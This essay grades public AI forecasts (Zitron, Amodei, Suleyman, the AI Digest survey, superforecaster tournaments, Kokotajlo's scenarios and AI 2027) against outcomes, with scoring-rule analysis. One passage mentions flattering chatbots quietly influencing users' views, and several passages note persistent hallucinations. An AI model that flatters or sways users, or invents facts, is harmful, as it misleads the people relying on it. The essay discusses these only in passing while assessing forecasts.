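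There is little to score yet on the largest question about AI, which is when machines will be able to do most economically valuable work. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasts of this date in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* and concluded that the field lacks the settled forecasts needed to check anyone's calibration. Someone with an excellent record of forecasting benchmark results a year ahead deserves to be heard on the question, but that record is weak evidence for any particular date they give.

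## Grading a sceptic and two optimists by the same rules

Ed Zitron, Dario Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman have made public statements about AI, on known dates, that others now quote against them. Zitron, whose newsletter reportedly has 80,000 subscribers, wrote throughout 2024 that generative AI (programs that produce text, pictures or video) had little room left to improve. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and later of the chatbot company Inflection, said in June 2023 that hallucinations would be largely eliminated by 2025.

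The grades below follow the rules already described. Each vague word is given the same loose interpretation throughout, and a forecast still counts as correct if it comes true late by up to a tenth of the period it covered. Claims about capability, mechanism and business are graded separately.

### Had generative AI peaked?

In March 2024, Zitron wrote in *Have We Reached Peak AI?* that AI could do "not that much, and not much more in the future". Elsewhere in the article he only asked questions, such as "what if" AI can't do much more than it does now, and a defender could say that these aren't predictions. But late that year, in *Godot Isn't Making it*, he quoted those questions and told readers he had warned them in March that generative AI had already peaked, so it is fair to judge the questions by his own reading of them.

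In *Pop Culture*, published on 8 July, Zitron (2024) wrote that generative AI was "peaking, if it hasn't already peaked", that it could only do more of the same, faster, and that it wasn't getting much more efficient. He also assured readers that Sam Altman had nothing secret to reveal in the next few months that would prove these claims wrong.

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 that September, and by early 2026 AI agents were writing compilers. The journalist Kelsey Piper reviewed Zitron's work in *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (The Argument, April 2026). She writes that by almost every measure AI improved much faster from 2024 to 2026 than in the two years before, and that a model as good as GPT-4 costs about a thousandth of what GPT-4 did at its release. Zitron's claim is therefore false, even if "not much more" allows for modest improvement.

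Some of Zitron's readers disagree. On the forum Hacker News, simianwords collected his statements from 2024, including one that generative AI could only get better "in a linear fashion". Someone replied that benchmark scores do rise linearly, so Zitron was right. But a score out of 100 can't grow exponentially for long, however much the system improves, and the length of task that models can complete has grown roughly exponentially. Zitron didn't say what he was measuring, so we can't tell whether that claim was right. His statement that AI couldn't do much more doesn't depend on which measure is used.

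His remark that OpenAI's video program Sora "is not going to generate movies" also needs to be split into two claims, one about Sora and one about AI video in general. The first looks right, since one of his defenders on Hacker News points out that Sora is no longer around. The second has done worse. Luu reports that people now use AI-generated footage quite a bit and that it is disrupting cheaper video work.

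Piper thinks it was plausible in 2024 to worry that AI was peaking, and says she shared the worry. GPT-4 was interesting mainly as a sign of what later models might do, and if bigger models had disappointed, some AI companies would probably have gone bankrupt. Zitron also had evidence that businesses were getting little from the technology. The accounting firm KPMG had bought 47,000 subscriptions to Microsoft's AI assistant without measuring how much value its staff got from it, and Salesforce told investors not to expect a material contribution from its AI products in the coming financial year.

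This evidence was about what AI was worth to businesses in early 2024. It supported doubt about the next models, but not the claim that they couldn't be much better. Zitron based that claim partly on a remark by Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the models in its laboratory weren't much more advanced than the public ones. Her remark was a good reason to expect no surprise that month, but it gave little reason to rule out surprises later.

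### The reasons he gave

In a 2024 podcast episode, Zitron listed four "intractable problems" that would stop generative AI from going much further: its energy demands, its computing demands, its hallucinations and its need for more training data. In his articles he added the transformer architecture itself. At the end of July, he wrote in *How Does OpenAI Survive?* that he saw no signs that it could do significantly more than it already did.

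Today's language models do much more and are still transformers, so the architecture was not the limit. Because Zitron named the architecture, his defenders can't reply that newer models use a different approach, as they might if he had said only "chatbots". Training a transformer by trial and error, or letting it run code, doesn't change its architecture.

The same article also has the best evidence on whether he should have known better. In it, Zitron discussed a Reuters report that OpenAI was working on a technology for advanced reasoning called Strawberry. He thought success might take "entirely new branches of psychology and mathematics", which made it "very, very unlikely". The project became o1, which OpenAI released about six weeks later. He was entitled to doubt a product nobody outside the company had seen, and he admitted that he might not know everything about OpenAI's research,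 but he had no good grounds for putting the chance so low.

Zitron's prediction about hallucinations has held up better. He wrote in March 2024 that "hallucinations are not going away," and they haven't. But he drew the wrong conclusion from this. As Luu reconstructs his argument, hallucinations were already as rare as they would ever be, so AI could never perform much better than it did in 2024. That doesn't follow if something else can catch the errors. Luu wrote in 2024 that AI could program halfway decently if run in a loop until the code compiled and passed its tests. Because he published this at the time, it is good evidence that a non-specialist could see the flaw then.

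**Training data** is a similar case. Zitron doubted that there was enough to train models beyond the next generation, and warned that training them on text written by other models could make them worse, a problem known as model collapse. He was largely right that companies were running out of new text, as others said that year. But developers found other ways to improve the models, including reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can mark. Luu says this prediction also seemed wrong at the time, because he thought of several ways to generate training data within minutes of learning what such a task looks like. He doesn't say when that was, so his judgment may reflect hindsight, which makes it weaker evidence than his published remark about the loop.

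The energy and computation claims are harder to grade. The price of a given capability fell, which counts against the idea that efficiency had stalled. But companies spent the savings on larger systems, and Piper agrees that many of the promised data centres have been delayed and some cancelled. Computation and electricity limit the industry, though they didn't stop models from improving over these two years.

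### Business claims with a clear answer

Google had said its chatbot, Gemini, would reach 500 million users by the end of 2025. Zitron called the number "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", and named its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to Luu, Gemini reached 750 million. Unless that figure is badly off, Zitron's prediction failed by a wide margin.

It was also a poor prediction at the time, regardless of Gemini's quality. Zitron had been saying that Google was desperate for growth and was pushing AI into everything it made. Dennis Snell, who read Luu's draft, pointed out that if this was so, Google could raise Gemini's user count as high as it liked. Luu goes further and argues that a truly desperate Google could easily have passed a billion users, so 750 million also disproves the claim that Google was desperate. That seems too strong, since nobody outside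 Google knows how hard it tried.

In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Meta, Google and Microsoft no longer really knew how to grow. In 2025 revenue rose by 22% at Meta, 15% at Google's parent Alphabet and 17% at Microsoft, and it grew faster at all three in the first half of 2026. Some of this growth may come from the AI boom itself. Zitron had pointed out that much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was credit for using Microsoft's computers, which would return to Microsoft as revenue. But all three companies were also growing in 2023, when they earned far less from AI, so his claim was already wrong when he made it.

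Zitron also gave the whole industry a deadline in March 2024, when he wrote that AI had "three quarters to prove itself before the apocalypse comes", which he said would savage the revenues of the biggest technology companies. The three quarters ended that December without a crash. In late June 2024, a Goldman Sachs analyst said investors' enthusiasm might fade if important uses didn't become more apparent within 12 to 18 months. "I think he's being optimistic," Zitron commented. The analyst's prediction applied only if important uses didn't become more apparent, so it can't be wrong if they did. Zitron's comment implies that enthusiasm would fade sooner, and it didn't. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it had raised $122 billion.

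### OpenAI: collapse, or raise far more money

Critics often quote Zitron as predicting that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. A post on r/accelerate, a Reddit forum for people who welcome rapid AI progress, listed this among his failures. Luu read the original and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI did raise the money, so Luu defends Zitron on this point, though he is otherwise scathing about him. Luu left the forecast out of his own review. He considers it nearly a tautology, because OpenAI itself expected to lose money.

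Zitron's prediction in *How Does OpenAI Survive?* was conditional. He wrote, "What I am not saying is that OpenAI will for sure collapse," and said he believed it would raise another huge round. In September, he repeated in *The Subprime AI Crisis* that the company needed at least $3 billion and more likely $10 billion. In the autumn, in *OpenAI Is A Bad Business*, he expected it to raise $6.5 billion and then need more. Quoting only the word "collapse" from these articles leaves out the condition.

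But the July article also contains a claim that could fail. Zitron listed five things OpenAI would have to do to survive for more than two years:

- manage its difficult relationship with Microsoft
- raise more money than any start-up ever had, and keep doing so
- make a breakthrough that cut its costs enormously
- make another that gave its models uses no AI researcher had even thought possible
- have those uses both create new jobs and fully automate existing ones

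The two years ended in July 2026, and OpenAI was still in business. If all five conditions were necessary, it must have met them all. It met the second, and arguably the third, because the price of a given capability fell. But it did not meet the fourth as written, because researchers had discussed AI that could program by itself long before 2024. Taken literally, the list was wrong, although "collapse or raise more" was right. Zitron called the list a hypothesis, so he deserves a milder mark for it than for the remark about Gemini.

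He also misjudged the amounts. He guessed that OpenAI needed $20 billion over two years to stay competitive, and thought the company was very unlikely to be able to raise huge sums repeatedly. The single round announced in March 2026 was six times that figure. He wrote that OpenAI needed $10 billion or more a year in revenue, and that reaching it would mean replacing "entire chunks of the labor force". By March 2026 OpenAI was reporting $2 billion a month in revenue, with no sign of job losses on that scale.

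### How far to trust Luu's review

Luu published his review in late summer 2026. He had seen the r/accelerate list and couldn't tell whether its author had chosen the predictions fairly, so he decided to read Zitron himself. He asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, right or wrong, and skimmed or read the posts it linked to. He dropped unfalsifiable predictions, near-tautologies, and predictions that hadn't come due. He also dropped some he thought ChatGPT had misread, and says most of those would have counted as misses. He concluded that Zitron had been wrong about roughly everything.

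Dropping the misreadings helped Zitron and dropping the tautologies hurt him, but both choices are defensible. A bigger problem is that nobody knows which predictions ChatGPT left off this list, so a hit rate based on it would be unreliable.

Luu also graded alone, knew whose predictions he was grading, and plainly dislikes them. He writes that he first stopped watching the November talk after 90 seconds because it contained so much nonsense, and he quotes friends who agree. He began the review after four hours' sleep and thinks it almost certainly contains several errors. A reader found one, where Luu took a prediction to be about GPT-5 when it was probably about GPT-4.5. He also sometimes grades what a statement implies instead of the statement itself. Zitron said that Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, had no realistic buyer, and Luu took this to imply that it wouldn't sell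 for even $10 billion. It sold for $60 billion. The literal claim is also false, so the grade stands, but in a closer case grading the implication could change the result.

Luu treats Zitron's most scornful remarks as forecasts made with at least 99.9999% confidence. A reader who thinks the scorn was partly for show might put the confidence at 90%. The choice makes little difference under the Brier score, where the penalty for a wrong forecast is 1.00 at 99.9999% and 0.81 at 90%. Under the logarithmic score the penalties are 13.8 and 2.3, so Zitron's grade would depend mostly on his style.

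In Luu's favour, he discloses his interests, which are index funds and a few small investments in young companies, and he has been just as hard on optimists. His main examples don't depend on trusting him, since anyone can read Meta's accounts. Another grader with some sympathy for Zitron would probably grade some claims less harshly and count a few more as correct, but it is hard to see how she could defend the claim that AI had peaked.

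### "He isn't wrong, he's just early"

Luu often met this defence of Zitron. It can work for a claim about a bubble, because prices can stay too high for years before they fall, but it can't work for a claim about a peak. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, it would have peaked in 2026, and the claim that it peaked in 2024 would still be false. Some of Luu's correspondents avoid this problem by insisting that models haven't improved since 2023 or 2024.

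Some replies to simianwords argue that nobody can time the end of a bubble, so Zitron should be judged on his analysis rather than his dates. Zitron moved towards this position himself when he wrote, "I've realized now that it isn't super useful to attach things to time," though he stood by his prediction. Luu notes that he has given fewer dates since. The difficulty of timing a bubble is a fair reason to stop giving dates, but not to disregard the ones he already gave. Piper links to six occasions when he said the bubble was about to burst. Someone who keeps saying that will eventually be right if there is ever a crash, but the earlier misses should stay on the record.

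Zitron has said little about his wrong predictions. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* reports that when Vanity Fair asked about those he had made since 2024, he answered that he had learned a lot in those two years. On Reddit he has said that some of the hostility towards him arises because his thorough work frustrates people who aren't thorough. His best reply may be one he wrote in advance at the end of *How Does OpenAI Survive?*, where he asked readers who disagreed to show him the flaws in his logic or maths, and allowed that an unexpected breakthrough might prove him wrong.

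Zitron's main financial claim, that OpenAI will collapse, is still open. In July 2026 the Miami Herald (2026) quoted him as saying that the collapse would result from loss-making subscriptions, poor advertising revenue and the lack of a measurable return for customers. Around August, in *what happens if openai dies*, he suggested that a senior executive had left after eight months because she doubted her shares would pay off, though he said he was guessing. He gave no date for the collapse in either piece, so nobody can mark the claim wrong yet, and if OpenAI collapses in 2031, he can't take credit for predicting the timing.

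Zitron also told Vanity Fair that language models are probably a $30-billion-a-year industry once one removes "all of the insane financialization". OpenAI's reported revenue of $2 billion a month and the $2.3 to $2.5 billion a month reported for Anthropic in April 2026 come to more than $50 billion a year. Zitron doubts those figures and has suggested, while admitting he has no proof, that OpenAI counts free use of its models as sales. If either company sells shares to the public, it will have to publish audited accounts, which should show whether its revenue is real. But they can't be used to check his $30 billion estimate unless he says which revenue he counts as financialization.

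Piper thinks there is a better sceptical case than the one Zitron now makes. She cites an Epoch AI analysis which found that OpenAI made money by running GPT-5, but not enough to recover the cost of developing it before the next model replaced it. If competition keeps forcing companies to replace models that quickly, one or more could go bankrupt even though customers find the products useful. She also doubts that programming alone is a big enough market to pay for all the planned data centres, unless AI keeps improving. Zitron can't easily use these arguments, because they rely on company figures that he considers false. He also claims both that the companies are building far too much and that much of the building isn't happening. Both claims may be partly true, but overbuilding is less dangerous if much of the building isn't happening.

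### Amodei: 90% of code within six months

Optimists face hostile graders too. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) grades five predictions by AI leaders and the industry, and reports no clean wins. One was Altman's forecast that GPT-5 would arrive in the summer of 2025. OpenAI released it that August, but the scorecard entry is "Shipped (badly)". If the forecast was only about the date, it came true, and a grader who withholds credit because the product disappointed him is judging the product rather than the forecast.

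The same scorecard correctly marks Amodei's prediction as failed. The six months ended in September 2025, and the allowance for lateness on a six-month forecast is about 18 days. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May 2026. It would hardly have said "over 80%" if the share had passed 90%, so the prediction had apparently still not come true at Amodei's company eight months after the deadline.

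Amodei's "90% of code", without a qualification, means code in general, so the claim isn't met just because some teams may have reached 90% much earlier. The rest of the economy was almost certainly behind Anthropic. Piper reports that by April 2026 about 30% of the 500 largest American companies had a contract with one of the leading AI start-ups. Others may have used AI through Microsoft or Google, so this figure doesn't measure how much code AI wrote. Still, it seems unlikely from this that AI had been writing 90% of the economy's code since the previous autumn.

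The forecast was also overconfident when he made it. Anthropic puts Claude's share before February 2025 in the low single digits. If that means 3%, Amodei was predicting a thirtyfold rise in half a year, and as head of the company he could have known the starting point. But the share did rise from about 3% to over 80% in some fifteen months, so by May 2026 a forecast of no change would have been much further from the truth than his. He was right that models would soon take over most of the typing, at least at a company like his, but wrong about the date.

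Amodei can therefore say "only the timing was off" with more justification than Zitron can call his claim about the peak "early", because what Amodei predicted has largely happened where anyone has measured it. His prediction still missed its date, which mattered to people who planned their hiring or their studies around September 2025. They might also have misread the percentage, since a programmer whose tools write 90% of the lines still has to decide what to build and check that it works.

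### Suleyman: hallucinations largely gone by 2025

"By 2025" could mean before the year began or before it ended. If it meant before the year began, the prediction clearly failed, since Oliver Habryka, who graded Gary Marcus harshly on other points, agreed that nobody had found a robust solution to hallucinations in 2024. If it meant before the year ended, the verdict depends on what "largely eliminated" means. Suppose a chatbot invented something in 20% of its answers in 2023 and in 4% at the end of 2025. The rate would have fallen by four fifths, but a lawyer who asked it a hundred questions would still get about four answers with something made up.

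Zitron's statement that AI companies "cannot fix" hallucinations needs the same treatment. If we read it as saying that the errors won't become rare enough to ignore, we must read Suleyman's prediction as saying that they would. Suleyman was also wrong by that standard at the end of 2025. In the 2026 study of electricity news described earlier, a model added unsupported details to what it extracted from most of the articles. The study tested one model on one task, so it doesn't give a general error rate, but its result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the problem had largely disappeared.

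It was reasonable in June 2023 to hope for fewer hallucinations, but a deadline of 18 to 30 months was bold because nobody had shown a method that removed them. In July 2023 Murati told Bloomberg that hallucinations were one of her biggest worries, according to Zitron. Suleyman also had a commercial interest in the issue, since Inflection made a chatbot. Developers have since found ways to catch many errors, such as running code and searching the web, but the models still produce them, so the sceptic's forecast on this question has been better so far.

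### The grades

| Statement | Date | Outcome | Reasonable then? | Model of the technology supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zitron: generative AI is peaking and can do little more | March and July 2024 | False | The worry was, the certainty wasn't | No: transformers went on improving |
| Zitron: hallucinations are not going away | March 2024 | True so far, no deadline | Yes | Partly: errors remain, but they didn't cap performance |
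| Zitron: there may be too little data to get past the next generation | July 2024 | False as a limit on progress | Partly: the shortage of new text was real | No: he left out other ways to train |
| Zitron: AI has three quarters before a crash | March 2024 | False | Fear of a bubble was, the deadline wasn't | Not tested: a later crash is still possible |
| Zitron: OpenAI will collapse or raise far more money | 2024 | True, but almost bound to be | Yes | Hardly tested |
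| Zitron: OpenAI must meet five conditions to last more than two years | July 2024 | False as written | Partly, as a hypothesis | No: it survived without meeting the fourth |
| Zitron: Meta is dying, and Google and Microsoft can't grow | November 2024 | False | No | No |
| Zitron: 500 million Gemini users is absurd | For the end of 2025 | False, on Luu's figure | No | No |
| Zitron: OpenAI will collapse because of its losses | July 2026 | Open, no deadline | Arguable | Not yet tested |
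| Amodei: AI will write 90% of code within six months | March 2025 | False; over 80% at Anthropic by May 2026 | The direction was, the date wasn't | Largely, at Anthropic |
| Suleyman: hallucinations will be largely eliminated by 2025 | June 2023 | False | The hope was, the deadline wasn't | Not so far |

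## What the dated records of AI forecasts show

Zitron, Amodei and Suleyman chose their own subjects and seldom stated a probability, so graders had to supply much of the information they needed to score the predictions. Organisers of surveys and tournaments avoid this problem by asking many people the same questions and setting the deadlines in advance. Steinhardt's 2021 contest was an early example, and at least some of the deadlines in several others have now passed.

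### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It received 421 sets of answers, mostly from people who followed it on X or read its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had worked or studied in AI, most of them for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction above 10%.

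Five of the questions were about benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking contests, OSWorld tests everyday computer use, and FrontierMath has several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems. Two more were about effects in the world: the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem.

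| Question | Starting figure given | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Public concern | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

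The combined FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but this is less impressive than it looks because two errors offset each other. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. If more people had answered early, the combined forecast would have been too low.

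Several of the forecasts may have missed because they started from a wrong figure for current performance. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, but *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) acknowledges that an American government institute had measured 45%. The Cybench forecast was too low. On SWE-bench, some respondents reasoned from o3's reported 72%, which the organisers didn't count because o3 had been allowed five attempts at each problem. The SWE-bench forecast was too high.

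The $4.7 billion revenue figure was also out of date, since it relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By December the correct total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The old figure therefore explains about two fifths of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing about 4.8-fold in a year, which few people expected.

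Respondents could also give a range that they thought was 80% likely to contain the result. Across the five benchmarks, 557 of the 684 ranges (81%) contained the result, very close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges did. The benchmark figure is based on only five outcomes, however many people forecast them, and a different year could have produced a worse match.

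Benchmark scores are easier to forecast, probably because they have a published history and usually a maximum, and companies work hard to raise them. Revenue has no maximum and depends on what customers will pay for, while public concern depends on what else people are worried about. Epoch AI attributes the weaker forecasts of real-world effects partly to a lack of good data to extrapolate. Revenue was nearly twice as high as respondents expected, and public concern was less than a third of what they expected, so they didn't simply expect too much or too little from AI.

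A correct benchmark forecast may be a poor guide to AI's effects on real work. Someone who correctly forecast a RE-Bench score of 1.13 could still be wrong about how soon AI will replace engineers, because RE-Bench problems are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of its models' dangerous capabilities. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% every time. But in May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues had written that the weapons question would count as ambiguous, because OpenAI had replaced the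 rating system. Leaving that question out improves the score to 0.14, so whether the group did better than saying 50% every time depends on how that one question is resolved.

Epoch AI also compared people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group forecast faster progress on benchmarks, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates scored slightly better, by a margin that chance alone would equal or exceed about 39% of the time (*p* = 0.39). Even a clear difference wouldn't have settled which group is right about the more distant future, since people expect a long wait for different reasons. Some think benchmark scores will rise slowly, and others think high scores will matter less than people suppose.

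Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, later wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

### Superforecasters and experts

The survey's respondents had chosen to take part, and most of them followed AI closely. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a wider range of views in its 2022 tournament, where 169 superforecasters and specialists in various fields forecast 172 questions about threats to humanity. It has since graded the 38 questions that have come due. On four AI questions, the probabilities the two groups gave to what actually happened were low:

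| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 2.3% chance, that is weak evidence against the forecaster, because unlikely events do happen. Four such outcomes are stronger evidence if they are independent, but these four all depended on the same progress in language models. If they were independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four at about 3 in 100,000. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance would still be at most 2.3%, the lowest of the four figures. The superforecasters did badly on AI under either assumption, though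 how badly depends on how closely the outcomes were linked.

The specialists did better on AI, but worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. In each case the specialists expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate only when progress was fast. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

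The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but the institute found no evidence that it was more accurate than simply extending the current trend. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, argues that single breakthroughs can't be predicted but that long-run progress in many fields is regular enough to extrapolate. The tournament's results fit that argument, though they suggest that experts add little to the extrapolation.

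The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters. In November and December 2025 it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

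A reader of that article pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that had not been solved before. Five out of 15 is compatible with an underlying success rate of about 12% to 62% (a 95% interval), so the result is weak evidence of how much better the model was. The forecast was still wrong, because it was about the best score, not the underlying ability. The panel was also far from unanimous, since a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

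In the spring of 2026, panel members expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

### What 2026 Looks Like

Some forecasters write a scenario, a connected story of what will happen year by year. Daniel Kokotajlo published one called "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the scenario with him and called it "frighteningly accurate".

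Kokotajlo expected excitement about chatbots to grow in 2023, with enough revenue to repay training costs of more than $100 million. He foresaw the conflict between the United States and China over chips, though he put it in 2024 and it began in 2022. For 2025, he wrote that developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work longer before answering, with several copies calling on one another. This describes today's reasoning models and agents well. He also expected AI assistants to become useful in 2026 without yet adding to economic growth.

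Kokotajlo expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse. His story also had AI propaganda dividing the internet until liberals and conservatives used entirely separate technology. He says he basically missed on this, although he thinks the effect could be as large as he predicted without anyone having noticed. One of Collier's readers argued that the prediction was right, because recommendation systems and flattering chatbots influence people less visibly. But the separate technology Kokotajlo described did not appear, and almost any use of AI online would satisfy the reader's version.

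Kokotajlo was right about agents but partly wrong about how developers would build them. He thought companies would train language models on games, especially the negotiation game Diplomacy. They used mathematics, programming and web research problems instead.

The scenario is impressive, but hard to score. Kokotajlo gave no probabilities for most of its events, never expected every detail to come true, and says he was somewhat lucky with the exact years. He and Collier graded it in conversation, without setting a scoring rule in advance. People also revisit this scenario because so much of it came true. Nobody has collected the other scenarios that people wrote in 2021, so we don't know what share of them were as accurate.

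### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo wrote his next scenario, *AI 2027* (April 2025), with Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group he had founded. In it, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group's own review, concluded that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

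A pace of 1 means that a quantity is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast as predicted. For example, the story predicted that a leading company would reach a value of $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months, so by this simple reckoning its value grew at between a third and a half of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The top score on SWE-bench Verified was well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of 85%.

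The authors grouped 15 such predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave figures from 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors prefer the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which they consider less informative than what the systems can do. That reason is sensible, and the lower figures make their forecast look worse, so they can't have chosen them to flatter themselves. But they don't report having decided how to weight the predictions before they saw the results.

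The choice affects the date the authors now expect. In the story, the dramatic changes happen 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, they would happen after 32 to 51 months, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July 2026 the authors put the pace closer to 75%, which would put the changes between August 2027 and the end of 2028. In their first grading, they also accounted for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

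Some of the "actual" values are estimates. One prediction was about how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers. After it was published, METR released a trial in which programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The forecasters then lowered their estimate of the speedup for that period, and their new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year. The grade therefore shows almost no progress, although they believe there was a good deal. The AI Futures Project says this is "arguably" too harsh on the forecast. An outsider can't determine whether it is, because both estimates are the forecasters' own judgments.

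Computing power is hard to check too. The authors guess that no company had trained a model with much more computation than GPT-4.5, but say they are extremely uncertain. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compiled a record of 62 AI systems and found no estimate of training computation for any of the closed models from 2026 in that record.

The grading also used two baselines for one prediction, the growth in the length of coding task that AI could complete. Growth was 66% of the pace shown on the graph as first published. That graph contained an error, and growth was 104% of the pace in a central version of the forecasters' original model. The 66% figure is the right one for judging whether the published forecast came true.

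*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* judges most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 to be on pace, without giving them a number. Some were easy predictions, and the authors admit that one long passage was already true when they wrote it. Others used undefined words, such as "frequently". A reader of the LessWrong copy objected that nobody can grade claims about whether a model is "aligned", meaning it reliably has the goals its makers intended, until something goes badly wrong.

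A deeper problem with measuring a forecast by pace is that any shortfall counts as a delay, so a forecast that is wrong about the course of events can still get a respectable percentage. The forecasters' method does include a check for whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they make that judgment themselves.

Using an outside grader removes the conflict of interest but not the other problems. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from another well-known essay, which forecast human-level AI by 2027. It rates three as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that freely available models would fade away. The grader states what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes the grades easier to challenge, but "on track" is still a forecast that the prediction will come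 true.

### Predictions of human-level AI

People have long predicted human-level AI. In Armstrong and Sotala's collection of 95 such predictions, the experts' predictions looked much like earlier ones that had already failed. If people in every decade say human-level AI is about 20 years away, the predicted date gets a year later every year.

Until human-level AI arrives, the record can only show that predictions of its date were too early, so that history doesn't show that today's predictions are wrong. Someone who predicted it by 1990 has already failed, but nobody can yet have succeeded, and we can't tell whether a forecast of 2030 is better than one of 2060. Kokotajlo told Collier that Shane Legg, who predicted it for the late 2020s, was among the people who had been most right. Many other forecasters have moved towards Legg's date, but their agreement doesn't show that he was right.

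The event also lacks an agreed definition. Sarma and colleagues report that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. One year earlier, the dates were 2060 and 2164. Rewording the same definition can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. Two people who expect much the same technology may therefore seem to disagree by decades.

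The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament has a workable rule for judging whether artificial general intelligence exists in 2030: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who writes about advanced AI, must say that it does. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%. Anyone will be able to check what Bostrom says, though the result will depend on one man's opinion.

Another prediction can be tested sooner: Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for naming a date, but had to supply a more precise definition to make the prediction gradable. It put the chance of meeting that definition by the deadline at about 6%. If the date passes without such a system, Anthropic could still say that it meant something less demanding.

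Forecasters keep revising their dates before the outcome is known. The *AI 2027* forecasters moved theirs later during 2025. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adjusted their model using revenue and the speed-up of AI research. The AI Futures Project (2026) titled its update that November "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". A judge should keep each version with its date, because otherwise the forecasters will eventually be able to point to one that was right.

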